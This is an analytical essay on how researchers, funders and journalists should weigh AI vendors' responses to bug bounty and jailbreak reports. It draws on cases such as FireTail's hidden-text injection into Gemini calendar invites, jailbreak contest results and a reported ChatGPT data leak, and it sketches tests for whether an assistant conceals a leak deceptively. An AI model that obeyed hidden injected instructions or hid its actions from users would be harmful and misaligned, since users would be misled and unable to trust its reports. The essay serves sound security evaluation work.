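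For its 2024 contest, Anthropic chose questions that stood in for real danger but were not hazardous to share. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question but only four on the hardest. With that question on the list, at most four reports could have won, however well the others did on the remaining nine.

Each contest also covers a narrow range of harm. While OpenAI was offering its biology prize for GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute tested the same model's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. The jailbreak didn't meet the terms of the biology prize, so an unclaimed prize would not have shown whether such a jailbreak existed.

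Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks is based on how broadly a jailbreak works, what capability an attacker gains, how much effort the technique takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, even if it works on everything.

A narrow jailbreak can also have large consequences. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that exposed some software vulnerabilities. The bypass would not have won them a prize for a universal jailbreak, but the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model for more than two weeks. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes the bypass as minor and says weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

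Readers may have no way to check a win in OpenAI's contests, because entrants sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications. OpenAI has a good reason to keep a working technique secret, especially one that might help someone make a weapon. But it could safely publish the number of entrants, the hours they spent and the number of questions answered, as Anthropic did in 2025.

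### When nobody wins

If a vendor doesn't report how many people entered, "nobody won" is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose each entrant has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak. With ten entrants, there is a 60 per cent chance that nobody wins. With a hundred, the chance is only 0.6 per cent, so the same result is much stronger evidence of safety.

Published participation numbers can also be easy to misread. Anthropic invited 405 people in 2024, but fewer than half were active. For the 2025 challenge, Anthropic gives 339 as both the number of participants and the number who passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who failed that question.

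Anthropic's results are detailed enough to compare:

| System tested | Reported effort | Universal jailbreaks found by entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 contest | About 4,720 hours | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, public challenge | About 3,700 hours | 1, plus 1 borderline |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separate classifiers | 695,000 queries | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4, one combined classifier | 226,000 queries | 1 |
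| Claude Opus 4, two-stage check | 569,000 queries | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, latest version in the 2026 paper | 198,000 queries, about 1,740 hours | 0 |

The first zero came from a system too strict to sell, since it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. The zero for Opus 4 is more troubling because, as Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote, experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Someone who knew only the bounty result would have thought the system safer than it was.

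The last result of zero universal jailbreaks is based on only 198,000 queries. Entrants found four in 695,000 queries against the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce none about 32 per cent of the time, so this result alone can't establish that the newer system is harder to break. The calculation also assumes that every query is equally likely to succeed, which isn't true, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between the two tests.

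The skill of the entrants matters as much as their number. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute broke every leading model they tried. The time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. A vendor could reasonably cite this improvement, but contest entrants who gave up after an afternoon might have found nothing.

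ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying at Fable 5's launch that an external bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The 2025 challenge produced one undisputed universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If Fable 5 had been as easy to break, a 1,000-hour bounty would still have had about a three in four chance of finding none. Anthropic had stronger evidence than the bounty alone, because outside organisations had also tried and failed to find one, and the testing totalled thousands of hours. Even so, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

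## How researchers and funders misread a status, and how to weigh it

Most people who report AI behaviour never enter a contest with a published test, so they have to decide what a vendor's answer means after it arrives, when they may already be annoyed or delighted by it. In self-published accounts, some reporters take a vendor's acceptance of an output as agreement with their explanation for it. Others take a refusal as suppression, or a later change to the product as an admission.

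### A refused report about Gemini

*Training Data Vomit* (June 2026) is a community post on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. In it, a researcher describes an unusual kind of input that made Google's Gemini, inside Google Search, stop answering the question and produce long stretches of unrelated text. Some of the text looked like code for a business application, and one passage looked like a personal blog post by someone in the UK who struggled with everyday tasks. Google closed the report as "Intended Behavior". The same input later stopped working, and the researcher concludes that Google had secretly fixed a flaw it refused to recognise.

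The researcher documents the output fairly well, with 20 redacted screenshots, and says it recurred in dozens of separate conversations. The post also gives Google's reason for the closure, which was that the report presented no clear attack that would count as a security vulnerability under its rules. A reader can reasonably accept that Gemini produced strange text more than once and that Google refused the report. The researcher's other conclusions need more evidence:

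| What the researcher infers | What the post documents | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini leaked private data | Coherent text with code, names and email addresses | Gemini invented the text or repeated public web pages |
| Google refused the report to protect its budget | A closure without a reward | Google saw no attack that its rules cover |
| Google accepted that this was a "vulnerability" | The tracker kept the researcher's title, which contains the word | Nobody at Google edited the title |
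| Google repaired the flaw because of the report | The input stopped working | A routine update changed the behaviour |

People get models to write well-structured code and coherent diary entries every day, but the argument for a leak depends on the idea that a model can't "hallucinate" either. Gemini might still have repeated text from its training data, as ChatGPT did in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues. But a leak of memorised web pages would be very different from a leak of private records, and the researcher mentions both "public web scrapes" and "production logs belonging to actual users". The researcher doesn't report searching the web for a distinctive sentence from the blog post, which might have shown whether it was a real, public page. The researcher was right to redact the names and email addresses, but this means readers can't check them.

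Google's refusal is weak evidence against the more serious version of the claim. If its staff had found other people's private records in the output, they would probably have accepted the report. But it is unclear from the post whether anyone at Google looked for them.

#### Refusal as suppression

Google blocked further comments on the report and warned that escalating it outside official channels could lead to a ban from the programme. One can fairly object to that warning, but it isn't evidence that the finding was right, because Google could send the same warning to someone with a worthless report. The researcher also counts more than ten reports that Google closed in the same way, but if one rule excludes them all, the additional closures don't strengthen the evidence.

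*Gemini 3 Pro produced detailed hazardous-chemistry “safety curriculum” in Turkish*, a post by another Gemini user on Google's developer forum, describes a long session in which the model wrote something like a course on dangerous chemistry, framed as accident prevention. Google's reward programme had similarly closed the report, as "working as intended / hallucination", and the user responded by asking on the forum whether the output was expected. That seems a better response, because a security team's refusal doesn't settle what Google wants its model to write.

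Organisations can also misread a vendor's refusal to fix a flaw. *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, describes hidden commands that could make Gemini give false results affecting emails and calendar events. The OECD calls this an incident partly because Google refused to patch the flaw, and refers to "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm". Under the definitions that Longpre and colleagues use, a pathway to harm would only be a hazard, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Google's refusal may have left people exposed, but it isn't evidence that anyone had been harmed.

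#### A later change as an admission

Vendors often change products that work as intended, for instance to save computing power, so a change alone does not show that there was a bug. The Gemini researcher cites the saying "The patch defines the bug" to argue that Google would never have changed something that worked as intended, but has no record of a patch, only an input that stopped working.

The dates are also a problem. The researcher first says that Google patched the flaw after closing each report. A later passage says the behaviour stopped just over a month before the post, and that Google sent its dismissive message after that. All but two of the screenshots have file names dated 3 or 4 June. This may have an innocent explanation, since anyone can take a screenshot of an old conversation. But if the behaviour stopped before Google closed the report, the researcher's argument has the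 events in the wrong order. The post also contains a timeline in which Google refuses the report on day 3 and fixes the flaw on day 4. The researcher labels it satire and "a work of fiction", but a hurried reader could miss the label.

The security company Tenable (2025) connects its report to a change much more strongly. Its advisory describes a way to extract information that Gemini had saved about a user, such as their name and location. Tenable reported this on 4 April 2025, and Google filed a bug with the product team on 8 April and paid a bounty two days later. The advisory adds that Google rolled back the vulnerable model and that work on related features continues "thanks to this report". Tenable also limits its claims to what an attacker could obtain, so Google's actions support most of them.

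### An accepted report about ChatGPT

In *URGENT*, a report disclosed on Bugcrowd, Uzonyi (2026) says ChatGPT gave him what looked like somebody else's medical records while he was using it normally. Reviewers first closed his report as "Not reproducible" and treated a follow-up as a duplicate. After he filed another report, OpenAI reopened the case and told him that a broader internal review had validated the underlying technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions". The report was finally marked "Resolved", with a priority of P1 (critical) and a $2,000 reward.

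In his abstract, Uzonyi writes that OpenAI confirmed the text was authentic data belonging to another user. Further down, the same page states that OpenAI confirmed neither this nor the presence of any personal or health information in the text. OpenAI had acknowledged only unexpected output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information". A reader who saw "P1" and "Resolved" beside the abstract would probably conclude that OpenAI had admitted to a medical data breach.

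The acceptance is still good evidence that something was wrong with ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't normally pay for hallucinations, and a real leak would explain the critical rating well. But a different fault might also qualify. If software lost a user's text before it reached the model, the model could invent a coherent document, and OpenAI would want to fix that too. Only OpenAI can compare the output with its records.

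Uzonyi suggests that a shared cache may have mixed up two users' requests, or that a document search may have failed to restrict its results to his own files, but he says neither explanation has been confirmed. The title of the report OpenAI paid for names prompt injection as the cause, but Uzonyi now thinks no injection was involved. This is a good reason to doubt that Google endorsed the Gemini researcher's title by leaving it on a closed ticket.

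Uzonyi recommends that vendors check reports of leaked personal data against their internal records before closing them as not reproducible. This seems right, since the reporter can't do this. He also argues, much as the Gemini researcher does, that a model would be unlikely to invent such specific and consistent details. But models readily invent specific details, so the details are a reason to check the records but can't replace the check.

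Before the page became public, OpenAI had authorised Uzonyi to say only that he "successfully submitted a bug bounty report and received an award". A funder could rely on all of that statement.

### Invitations to private programmes

A vendor may also invite a researcher to test its products privately. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* announces Anthropic's 2024 contest for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic wanted help with future tests and was not judging what the researchers had already found. It invited roughly half of applicants, so an invitation was not especially selective.

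The names of some reporting channels may add to the confusion. One version of Anthropic's security policy directed jailbreak reports to an email address containing the words "model bug bounty". Someone who wrote to that address and got a polite reply could easily believe they had entered a bounty.

No published account seems to make this mistake outright. A researcher would probably make it in a CV or an application, with a phrase such as "recognised by Anthropic for jailbreak research". It would be accurate to write "Anthropic invited me to test its safeguards in 2024", and this is still worth including because it shows the applicant had access to the programme.

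### The risk for funders

There is no documented case of a funder awarding or refusing a grant because it misread a status. Funders rarely publish their reasons for individual decisions, so such cases could exist without outsiders knowing. Still, a reviewer with many applications might welcome a short verdict from a well-known company, and someone who has never used a bounty platform could mistake "P1, resolved" for peer review.

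A funder who treated acceptance as a mark of quality would favour the subjects that vendors pay for. Someone who studies data leaks could collect several bounties, while an equally careful colleague who studies misinformation might collect none, because very few vendors accept reports about misinformation. Over several rounds of grants, this could push researchers towards problems that vendors want to hear about, although independent funding is arguably more useful for the problems that vendors don't want to hear about.

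OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* takes a better approach. It invites applicants who have seen AI models fall short in security work to "show us the data that highlights those gaps" and asks for clear goals and methods, so a screenshot of a ticket would not be enough.

### How much a status should change a reader's mind

To weigh a status, a reader should ask how much likelier the vendor would be to give that answer if the claim were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation:

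odds after the status = odds before × (chance of the status if the claim is true ÷ chance of the status if it is false)

Suppose a report claims that the leaking assistant's leak recurs in ordinary use. With figures invented for illustration, say a reader is initially 30 per cent confident in claims of this kind, and thinks that vendors accept 30 per cent of the reports in which the claim is true and 10 per cent of those in which it is false. Among 1,000 such reports, 300 make a true claim, and vendors accept 90 of them. The other 700 make a false claim, and vendors accept 70. So 90 of the 160 accepted reports make a true claim, and an acceptance should raise the reader's confidence to 56 per cent. Of the 840 refused reports, 210 make a true claim, so a refusal should lower the reader's confidence to 25 per cent.

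These chances are low but not absurd. A vendor can refuse a report of a real leak because it is a duplicate, or because the leak happens too rarely. For example, OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold would rule out a leak that happens in 30 per cent of attempts. A vendor can also accept a report in which the claim about ordinary use is false, because a triager who follows the researcher's steps sees only what happens with that researcher's page and file.

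The reader should estimate separately how likely it is that the model is deceptive. Suppose the reader starts at 10 per cent, and thinks a vendor would accept the report 20 per cent of the time if the model is deceptive and 18 per cent if it isn't. The rates differ slightly because a concealed leak may look slightly more serious. In another batch of 1,000 reports, vendors would accept 20 of the 100 that involve a deceptive model and 162 of the other 900. An acceptance should therefore raise the reader's confidence only from 10 per cent to 11.

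| | The leak recurs in ordinary use | The model is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before the status | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of acceptance if the claim is true | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of acceptance if the claim is false | 10% | 18% |
| Confidence after an acceptance | 56% | 11% |
| Confidence after a refusal | 25% | 10% |

Readers may well disagree with these figures. If vendors accept 25 per cent of the reports with a false claim about ordinary use instead of 10, an acceptance raises confidence only from 30 to 34 per cent. The result is the same if they accept 90 per cent of the true claims and 75 per cent of the false ones, because only the ratio between the two rates matters. An acceptance from a programme that accepts nearly everything is therefore weak evidence.

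#### When the rules exclude the whole category

A programme that refuses every report of a certain kind will refuse true and false ones alike, so its refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1. A reader who thought such a report 30 per cent likely to be true should still think so after the refusal. Piao and colleagues class 103 of their 264 vendors (39 per cent) as restrictive, meaning that they reject AI reports or have no channel for any reports. A refusal or silence from one of these vendors is usually no evidence about whether the reported behaviour is real.

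Some of the vendors most supportive of AI reports exclude certain problems but make exceptions for demonstrable harm or a strong demonstration. An acceptance from these vendors can be much more informative than a refusal. Suppose such a vendor accepts 4 per cent of reports whose claim is true and 0.5 per cent of those whose claim is false. If a reader initially thought a claim was 30 per cent likely to be true, an acceptance would raise that to 77 per cent, while a refusal would lower it only to 29 per cent.

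#### Counting the same decision more than once

Applicants often list every stage that a report went through, such as "triaged", "rewarded" and "resolved". Each stage depends on the one before it. The reward panel may have relied on the triager's test, and the product team may have acted because the panel paid, so all three stages could rest on one analyst who saw the leak once. A reader who mistakenly treated them as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise their confidence that the leak recurs in ordinary use from 30 per cent to 92 per cent.

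Selective citation can make a vendor's acceptance look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose a researcher sends ten reports to support the same claim and mentions only the one that a vendor accepted. If the claim is false and vendors accept 10 per cent of such reports, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten is accepted. If the claim is true and they accept 30 per cent, the chance is 97 per cent. A reader who initially gave the claim a 30 per cent chance of being true, and then learned only that at least one of ten reports had been accepted, should raise that to 39 per cent. Had the researcher sent a single report and had it accepted, the reader should raise it to 56 per cent. These figures assume that vendors decide each report independently. If they don't, the number of attempts matters less.

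Anthropic also has to weigh statuses assigned by others, because it uses Claude to find vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms check many of the findings before reporting them to the projects. Anthropic's dashboard counts a finding as a true positive if a firm has confirmed that it is real, even if it is a duplicate or a "won't fix". But Anthropic warns that some of these judgements may be mistaken, and calls the count only "one proxy for impact". It considers the number of patches more reliable, although patches take longer to arrive.

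This doesn't clearly support the Gemini researcher's saying about patches. Open-source projects publish their code, so anyone can usually read what a patch changed, whereas people outside Google could see only that an input to Gemini had stopped working.

### What FLARE-AI adds

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to get better reports to more of the people who need them. They compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The forms had from 7 fields, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, to 53, on one from MITRE. Recipients wanted more detail, while reporters wanted shorter forms.

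FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the site blocks the report and directs them to the proper authorities. Other reporters identify the system, describe the flaw and its effects, and can add steps for reproducing it, supporting files, statistics and a session identifier that helps the vendor find its logs. They can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases.

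A well-completed FLARE-AI report would help a funder far more than a status, because it contains much of what someone needs to test the claim. But nobody tests the claim before the system sends it. The reporter chooses the severity rating and decides whether harm has occurred. Longpre and colleagues' sample report lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but the specific results in its description come from two other OpenAI models. It also records real-world harm, although the description covers only the reporter's own experiment. The sample only illustrates the format, but a real report could contain the same mismatches and still reach every recipient.

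Someone who writes "I reported this to OpenAI, MITRE and two incident databases" may have sent one untested report to four recipients. Sending it shows that the reporter took some trouble to warn people. It becomes evidence for the finding only if some of the recipients investigate and publish their results.

Researchers can report through an outside coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles vulnerabilities that affect several vendors and can approach companies the researcher doesn't know. It also has a record of the report outside the vendor's control, which could be useful if the vendor later disputes the date. But a case number from a coordinator or a vendor may only mean that somebody has opened a file. The organisers of a 2024 testing event went further by having an independent panel settle disputes over reports. A ruling from such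 a panel would deserve more weight than either side's account.

### Evidence better than a status

Researchers can produce much of the better evidence themselves. A reader judging the claim that the leak recurs needs the same kind of record as for a retest, including the failed runs. The Gemini researcher reports dozens of conversations in which the problem appeared, but not how many attempts failed to reproduce it, so nobody can calculate a rate. The researcher also varied one feature of the input and found that the behaviour occurred only within a certain range. That comparison is useful, but it can't establish what went wrong inside the model.

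Replication by another team would help even more. Suppose the team writes its own pages, uses its own files and makes enough attempts to confirm a true claim 80 per cent of the time and a false one only 5 per cent of the time. A successful replication would then raise a reader's confidence from 30 per cent to 87, compared with 56 for the vendor's acceptance. These figures are again invented, but a replication can easily be the stronger evidence because it tests the claim the reader cares about. The team should work from the researcher's code and exact settings as well as her written description, since small differences in how people run a test can change the rate considerably.

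To find out whether the assistant is deceptive, the researcher would have to compare conditions in which deception and plain obedience should lead to different results:

| Test | If the assistant simply obeys the page | If it is hiding the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Put a harmless instruction in the page | It leaves this out of the summary as often as it leaves out the leak | It mentions the harmless action more often |
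| Ask for a list of everything it did | It includes the transfer | It omits the transfer but lists other actions |
| Tell it beforehand that sending the line is allowed | It mentions the transfer about as often as before | It may mention the transfer more often |

She should also run a page with no instruction, to check that the instruction causes the leak. If her original page told the assistant to keep quiet about the transfer, the assistant could have omitted it out of obedience too, so she needs versions with and without that instruction. The assistant must also have an accurate record of its actions when she asks for the list.

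Suppose the assistant has that record and still denies the transfer. If the reader would expect this denial 50 per cent of the time from a deceptive assistant and 5 per cent of the time from one that isn't deceptive, their confidence that the assistant is deceptive should rise from 10 per cent to 53 per cent. That is still far from proof, but an afternoon's experiment would have raised their confidence much more than the vendor's acceptance did, which was only to 11 per cent.

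Outside evaluators with access to a laboratory can sometimes do even better, because they can examine its internal records and publish their own findings, with methods that readers can assess.

### Questions for a grant reviewer

- Which claim does the applicant want the status to support, and would the vendor have needed to test that claim before giving it?
- Which programme gave the status, on what date, and did its rules at the time cover this kind of behaviour?
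- How likely is it that the vendor would have given the same answer if the claim were false?
- How many reports has the applicant sent about this behaviour, and what happened to the others?
- How often did the behaviour occur, in how many attempts, and on which version and settings?
- What simpler explanation fits the same logs, and has the applicant tested it or asked for money to do so?
- Has anyone repeated the result with their own materials?

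## How journalists misread a vendor's response

Journalists have about a dozen words in a headline to describe a vendor's response. They often write that the company "confirms" a problem, "refuses to fix" it or has "quietly patched" it. Each phrase combines several claims, and a journalist who has seen only the researcher's account usually can't support all of them.

### What the three phrases require

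"Company confirms" is accurate if a spokesperson for the vendor agreed to the specific claim that follows. The spokesperson's full statement can establish this, but a ticket can show only that staff reproduced a report or filed a bug. *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* (Schoon, 2026) describes an event that server logs could establish. The article's summary, however, reports that Google confirmed Gemini "went rogue". That phrase suggests the model ignored limits it understood, but the testers may have set the limits badly. A reader would need Google's exact words to know whether it confirmed both the hacking and that description of it.

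The claim that a vendor "refuses to fix" a behaviour is true only if the vendor has decided to leave the behaviour alone, which is different from declining to pay for the report. The best evidence is the vendor's email to the researcher, which should include a reason. The ticket's history can show whether the vendor later changed its mind, as Google did within a day over Antigravity. The programme rules also help, because a reward panel can reject a report that the product team still plans to act on. Google left that possibility open in the ConfigConfusion case.

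The security company WithSecure described one refusal more carefully than most. According to *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin*, WithSecure reported a Gemini problem on 19 May 2024, and Google acknowledged an "Abuse Risk" on 30 May. The next day, Google said it already knew about the problem and would not fix it for the moment. A headline writer would probably cut "for the moment", making a temporary decision look permanent.

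The claim that a vendor "quietly patched" a behaviour requires the most evidence. It means that the behaviour stopped, that the vendor changed something in order to stop it, and that the vendor didn't tell people when it normally would have. Dated retests can establish only that the behaviour stopped. To show that the vendor changed something to stop it, a journalist needs the ticket or a statement from the vendor. To show that the vendor kept quiet, the journalist needs the release notes and whatever the vendor told the person who reported the behaviour.

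Researchers and vendors often agree to delay publication, so a vendor may also have an ordinary reason for not announcing a fix. The security company SafeBreach told Google in August 2025 that crafted messages could trick Gemini's voice assistant into unauthorised actions, such as controlling devices in someone's home. Google mitigated the problem in mid-November, according to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒* (2026), which covered the case the following June. During the nearly seven months in between, an outsider who noticed that the attack had stopped working could have written that Google had "quietly patched" Gemini, but the lack of an announcement would not have shown that Google was hiding anything from SafeBreach.

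### FireTail and the hidden text in Gemini

On 18 September 2025, the security company FireTail told Google that text invisible to people could change Gemini's answers. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* reports that Google responded with "no action". FireTail published its findings, and by 8 October news sites were reporting that Google would not fix the flaw.

The researcher, Viktor Markopoulos, tested the attack with calendar invitations. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, written under the name vict0ni, he describes an event that appeared in the calendar as "Meeting" but that Gemini presented to the user as optional. In another test, the hidden text named Barack Obama as the organiser and supplied a meeting link that led to FireTail's website. The victim didn't have to accept the invitation. FireTail also warned that hidden text in an email could make an assistant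 search an inbox and send out what it found, but the demonstrations described in the news stories all involved giving the user false information.

Google's reason for not fixing the Gemini vulnerability reached the public through FireTail. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as telling FireTail that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (tricking a person) and that taking action "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

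This argument has some merit. Anyone can already send an invitation that openly names a false organiser, and Google's (2023) criteria for AI reports excluded potentially harmful uses that were "already possible with other tools". But people can judge an invitation if they can see what is suspicious about it. Here the false details come from the user's own assistant, and the calendar doesn't show them. FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, replied that removing social engineering risks does make users safer, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*. He seems to have the better argument, especially since three rival assistants blocked the same attack.

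The headlines added to this exchange and left parts of it out:

| Outlet | Wording of the headline | What it adds | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| BleepingComputer | "Google won't fix new ASCII smuggling attack in Gemini" | The attack is new | Google's reason |
| Android Authority | "Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw" | Google announced this itself | Google's view that it isn't a security flaw |
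| BGR | "No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability" | A statement about Google's plans, and "terrifying" | BGR's own concession that it "might not technically be a security bug" |

Lifeboat Foundation's *Google won't fix new ASCII smuggling attack in Gemini* reposts the opening of BleepingComputer's story and keeps its wording. The attack was not very new. People were discussing this kind of invisible text in October 2024 under Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024), and Cyber Security News calls the technique "long-standing".

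Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) makes a weaker claim in its body than in its headline, saying only that "it sounds like" Google has no plans for a patch. The rest of the headline warns that the flaw could send the reader's sensitive information to a stranger, which FireTail warned about but did not demonstrate. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* first names Google as the source for the refusal and then, in the next paragraph, names Markopoulos.

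Both outlets also report that Google holds the end user responsible, but neither quotes Google saying so, and the words BGR quotes don't go that far. The claim is the journalists' interpretation of "social engineering", though a natural one. Both articles also describe a different way of hiding text from the one FireTail tested, so a reader who followed either article would not be repeating FireTail's test.

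Still, "won't fix" was a fair inference in October 2025, because Google had taken no action and had given a reason that would apply to any similar report. It was less fair to imply that Google was doing nothing about hidden instructions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes how Gemini removes unsafe links from its answers and may ask the user before deleting a calendar event. These defences would limit some of the harm FireTail warned about, though they probably wouldn't stop Gemini from naming the wrong organiser.

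### Errors in the reassuring direction

Some of the same coverage overstated how secure Google's competitors were. Android Authority wrote that ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot had protections, "proving these options to be secure", but FireTail had tested them against only one technique. FireTail later tested a related technique, described in its *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026). DeepSeek, which had failed the first test, resisted this one, while Gemini failed both. Resistance to one attack evidently doesn't reliably predict resistance to another, even a closely related one.

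A headline's tense can also reassure readers. In July 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Investigation reveals Google Gemini for Workspace flaw* described a flaw that "could have been exploited" for phishing, which sounds as if the danger had passed. But the article quotes 0din's researchers, who wrote that Google had published mitigations and that the technique "remains viable today". Anyone who read only the headline might have assumed that the mitigations had worked.

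Cases where a news outlet trusted a vendor's assurance and turned out to be wrong are harder to document, partly because somebody has to retest the product after the story runs. IT之家's article on SafeBreach comes close to showing such trust. It reports that Google mitigated the attack by improving its content classifiers, but doesn't mention a retest or a remaining success rate. Nobody seems to have shown that the mitigation failed, so the reassurance is unsupported rather than false. The headline makes the opposite mistake by announcing a flaw in Gemini without mentioning that Google had acted on it months earlier.

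### Why the coverage goes wrong

Security companies often publish flaws to sell protection against them. FireTail's follow-up calls monitoring of raw data, which FireTail sells, "the only reliable control point" and ends with an offer of a 14-day trial. Four of the six assistants it tested did not act on the hidden text, which undermines that claim. Cyber Security News repeated a similar product claim from the first disclosure as fact. FireTail's commercial motive gives it a reason to emphasise the worst case and the vendor's refusal, but doesn't make the test wrong, and FireTail published enough for others to check it.

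Vendors are also selective about when they respond. For *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini*, Tom's Guide asked Google for comment but had not received a reply when it published. Google has written at length about its work on hidden instructions, and says in one post that it is "continuously improving" Gemini's resistance to them. A vendor can thus get its general assurances into print while leaving a specific question unanswered, but its silence also leaves the researcher's version as the only one available.

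Because tickets are confidential, journalists often rely on each other. Android Authority, TechRadar and Tom's Guide all credit BleepingComputer, and Infopackets cites Android Authority. Their stories can then become the basis for an entry that looks official. Aviatrix, a security company, lists the FireTail case under the placeholder "CVE-2025-XXXX" with a severity of 7.5, and its references are three news stories. It also lists the affected versions as "up to October 2025", which might lead a reader to think that Google fixed the flaw that month.

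#### What this does to a count of cases

Refusals make better stories than routine repairs, because they offer a conflict and a continuing danger. Suppose a vendor receives 1,000 valid reports, repairs 900 of the problems and refuses to repair the other 100. If 2 per cent of the repairs and 30 per cent of the refusals become public, readers will see 18 repairs and 30 refusals. They would conclude that the vendor refuses 63 per cent of valid reports, when the true figure is 10 per cent. (All these figures are invented, but the effect requires only that refusals are more likely to become public.)

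The timing of publication adds to the distortion. SafeBreach reported its flaw to Google before FireTail did, and Google mitigated it. But FireTail's case was in the news 20 days after FireTail reported it to Google, while SafeBreach's took about ten months. Somebody who counted public Gemini cases at the end of 2025 would have included Google's refusal of FireTail's report but not its mitigation of SafeBreach's flaw.

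Databases built from news coverage can make this worse. The OECD monitor's entry on the FireTail case lists 24 articles, but only 13 are about it. The others cover subjects such as students who cheat with AI and OpenAI's plans to allow erotica. In notes marked as AI-generated, the monitor classifies 11 of the 13 as describing an "incident" and the other two, from SC Media and BGR, as describing a "hazard", because neither reported actual harm. All 13 concern the same report, so the number of articles measures publicity, not the number of people harmed.

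A vendor's repair doesn't necessarily change how an incident monitor labels a flaw. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025) covers three flaws that Google patched. The monitor's note describes them as "exploited", though its summary mentions only security researchers. Counting such entries would be a poor way to measure how often vendors leave problems unrepaired.

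### Checking a story

A journalist or a careful reader can check most stories of this kind with five questions:

1. **Which programme handled the report?** FireTail wrote to Google shortly before the company opened its AI reward programme, at a time when, as Google's managers admitted to researchers, "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar. The abuse rules of early 2025 covered design issues that "could lead to significant harm", as Google put it, but accepted hidden injections only if they changed the victim's account. FireTail's calendar test apparently didn't. It is safer to read the rules than news summaries of them, which can drop a word as important as "direct" from the exclusion of prompt injections, as SecurityWeek did.
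2. **What was the status, and on what date?** The journalist should ask to see the whole ticket, including its history. Dates need checking even in a researcher's own posts. FireTail's follow-up places its first disclosure in November 2025, although the press had covered it in October.
3. **Who said it?** A spokesperson, an engineer, a reward panel and a researcher paraphrasing an email have different authority. For FireTail's case, the public evidence of Google's position is a few phrases that FireTail passed on.
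4. **Has anyone else reproduced the behaviour?** Thirteen articles about one test are still one test. Nassi, Cohen and Yair separately showed that a calendar invitation could make Gemini delete events or reveal a user's emails. This makes FireTail's finding more plausible, but it isn't a reproduction, because they used their own attacks. A journalist with two test accounts could have asked FireTail for the invitation and tried it several times.
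5. **What does the vendor dispute?** It may deny the behaviour, the harm or its own responsibility. In the words BGR quotes, Google doesn't deny that Gemini read the hidden text. It denies that preventing this would protect anyone. A useful question for Google would have been whether it planned any change at all, with or without a reward.

### Three headlines, rewritten

The first headline below is hypothetical press coverage of the leaking assistant after its vendor marked the report "triaged" on HackerOne. The second is BGR's, and the third is also hypothetical and concerns SafeBreach's finding.

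| Headline | What the evidence doesn't support | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| "AI company confirms its assistant deceives users" | The vendor validated a leak, not a motive | "AI company validates report that a web page can make its assistant leak private text" |
| "Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability" | Google's future plans, and how frightened readers should be | "Google took no action on report that hidden text can mislead Gemini users, security firm says" |
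| "Google quietly patched Gemini voice flaw" | That Google concealed the change, or removed the flaw completely | "Google improved Gemini's filters after researchers reported a way to hijack its voice assistant" |

The headline "Google declines to act on Gemini hidden-text report" is only eight words long, and it would still be accurate if Google changed Gemini the following month. An editor could still reasonably complain that the new headlines are longer and duller.
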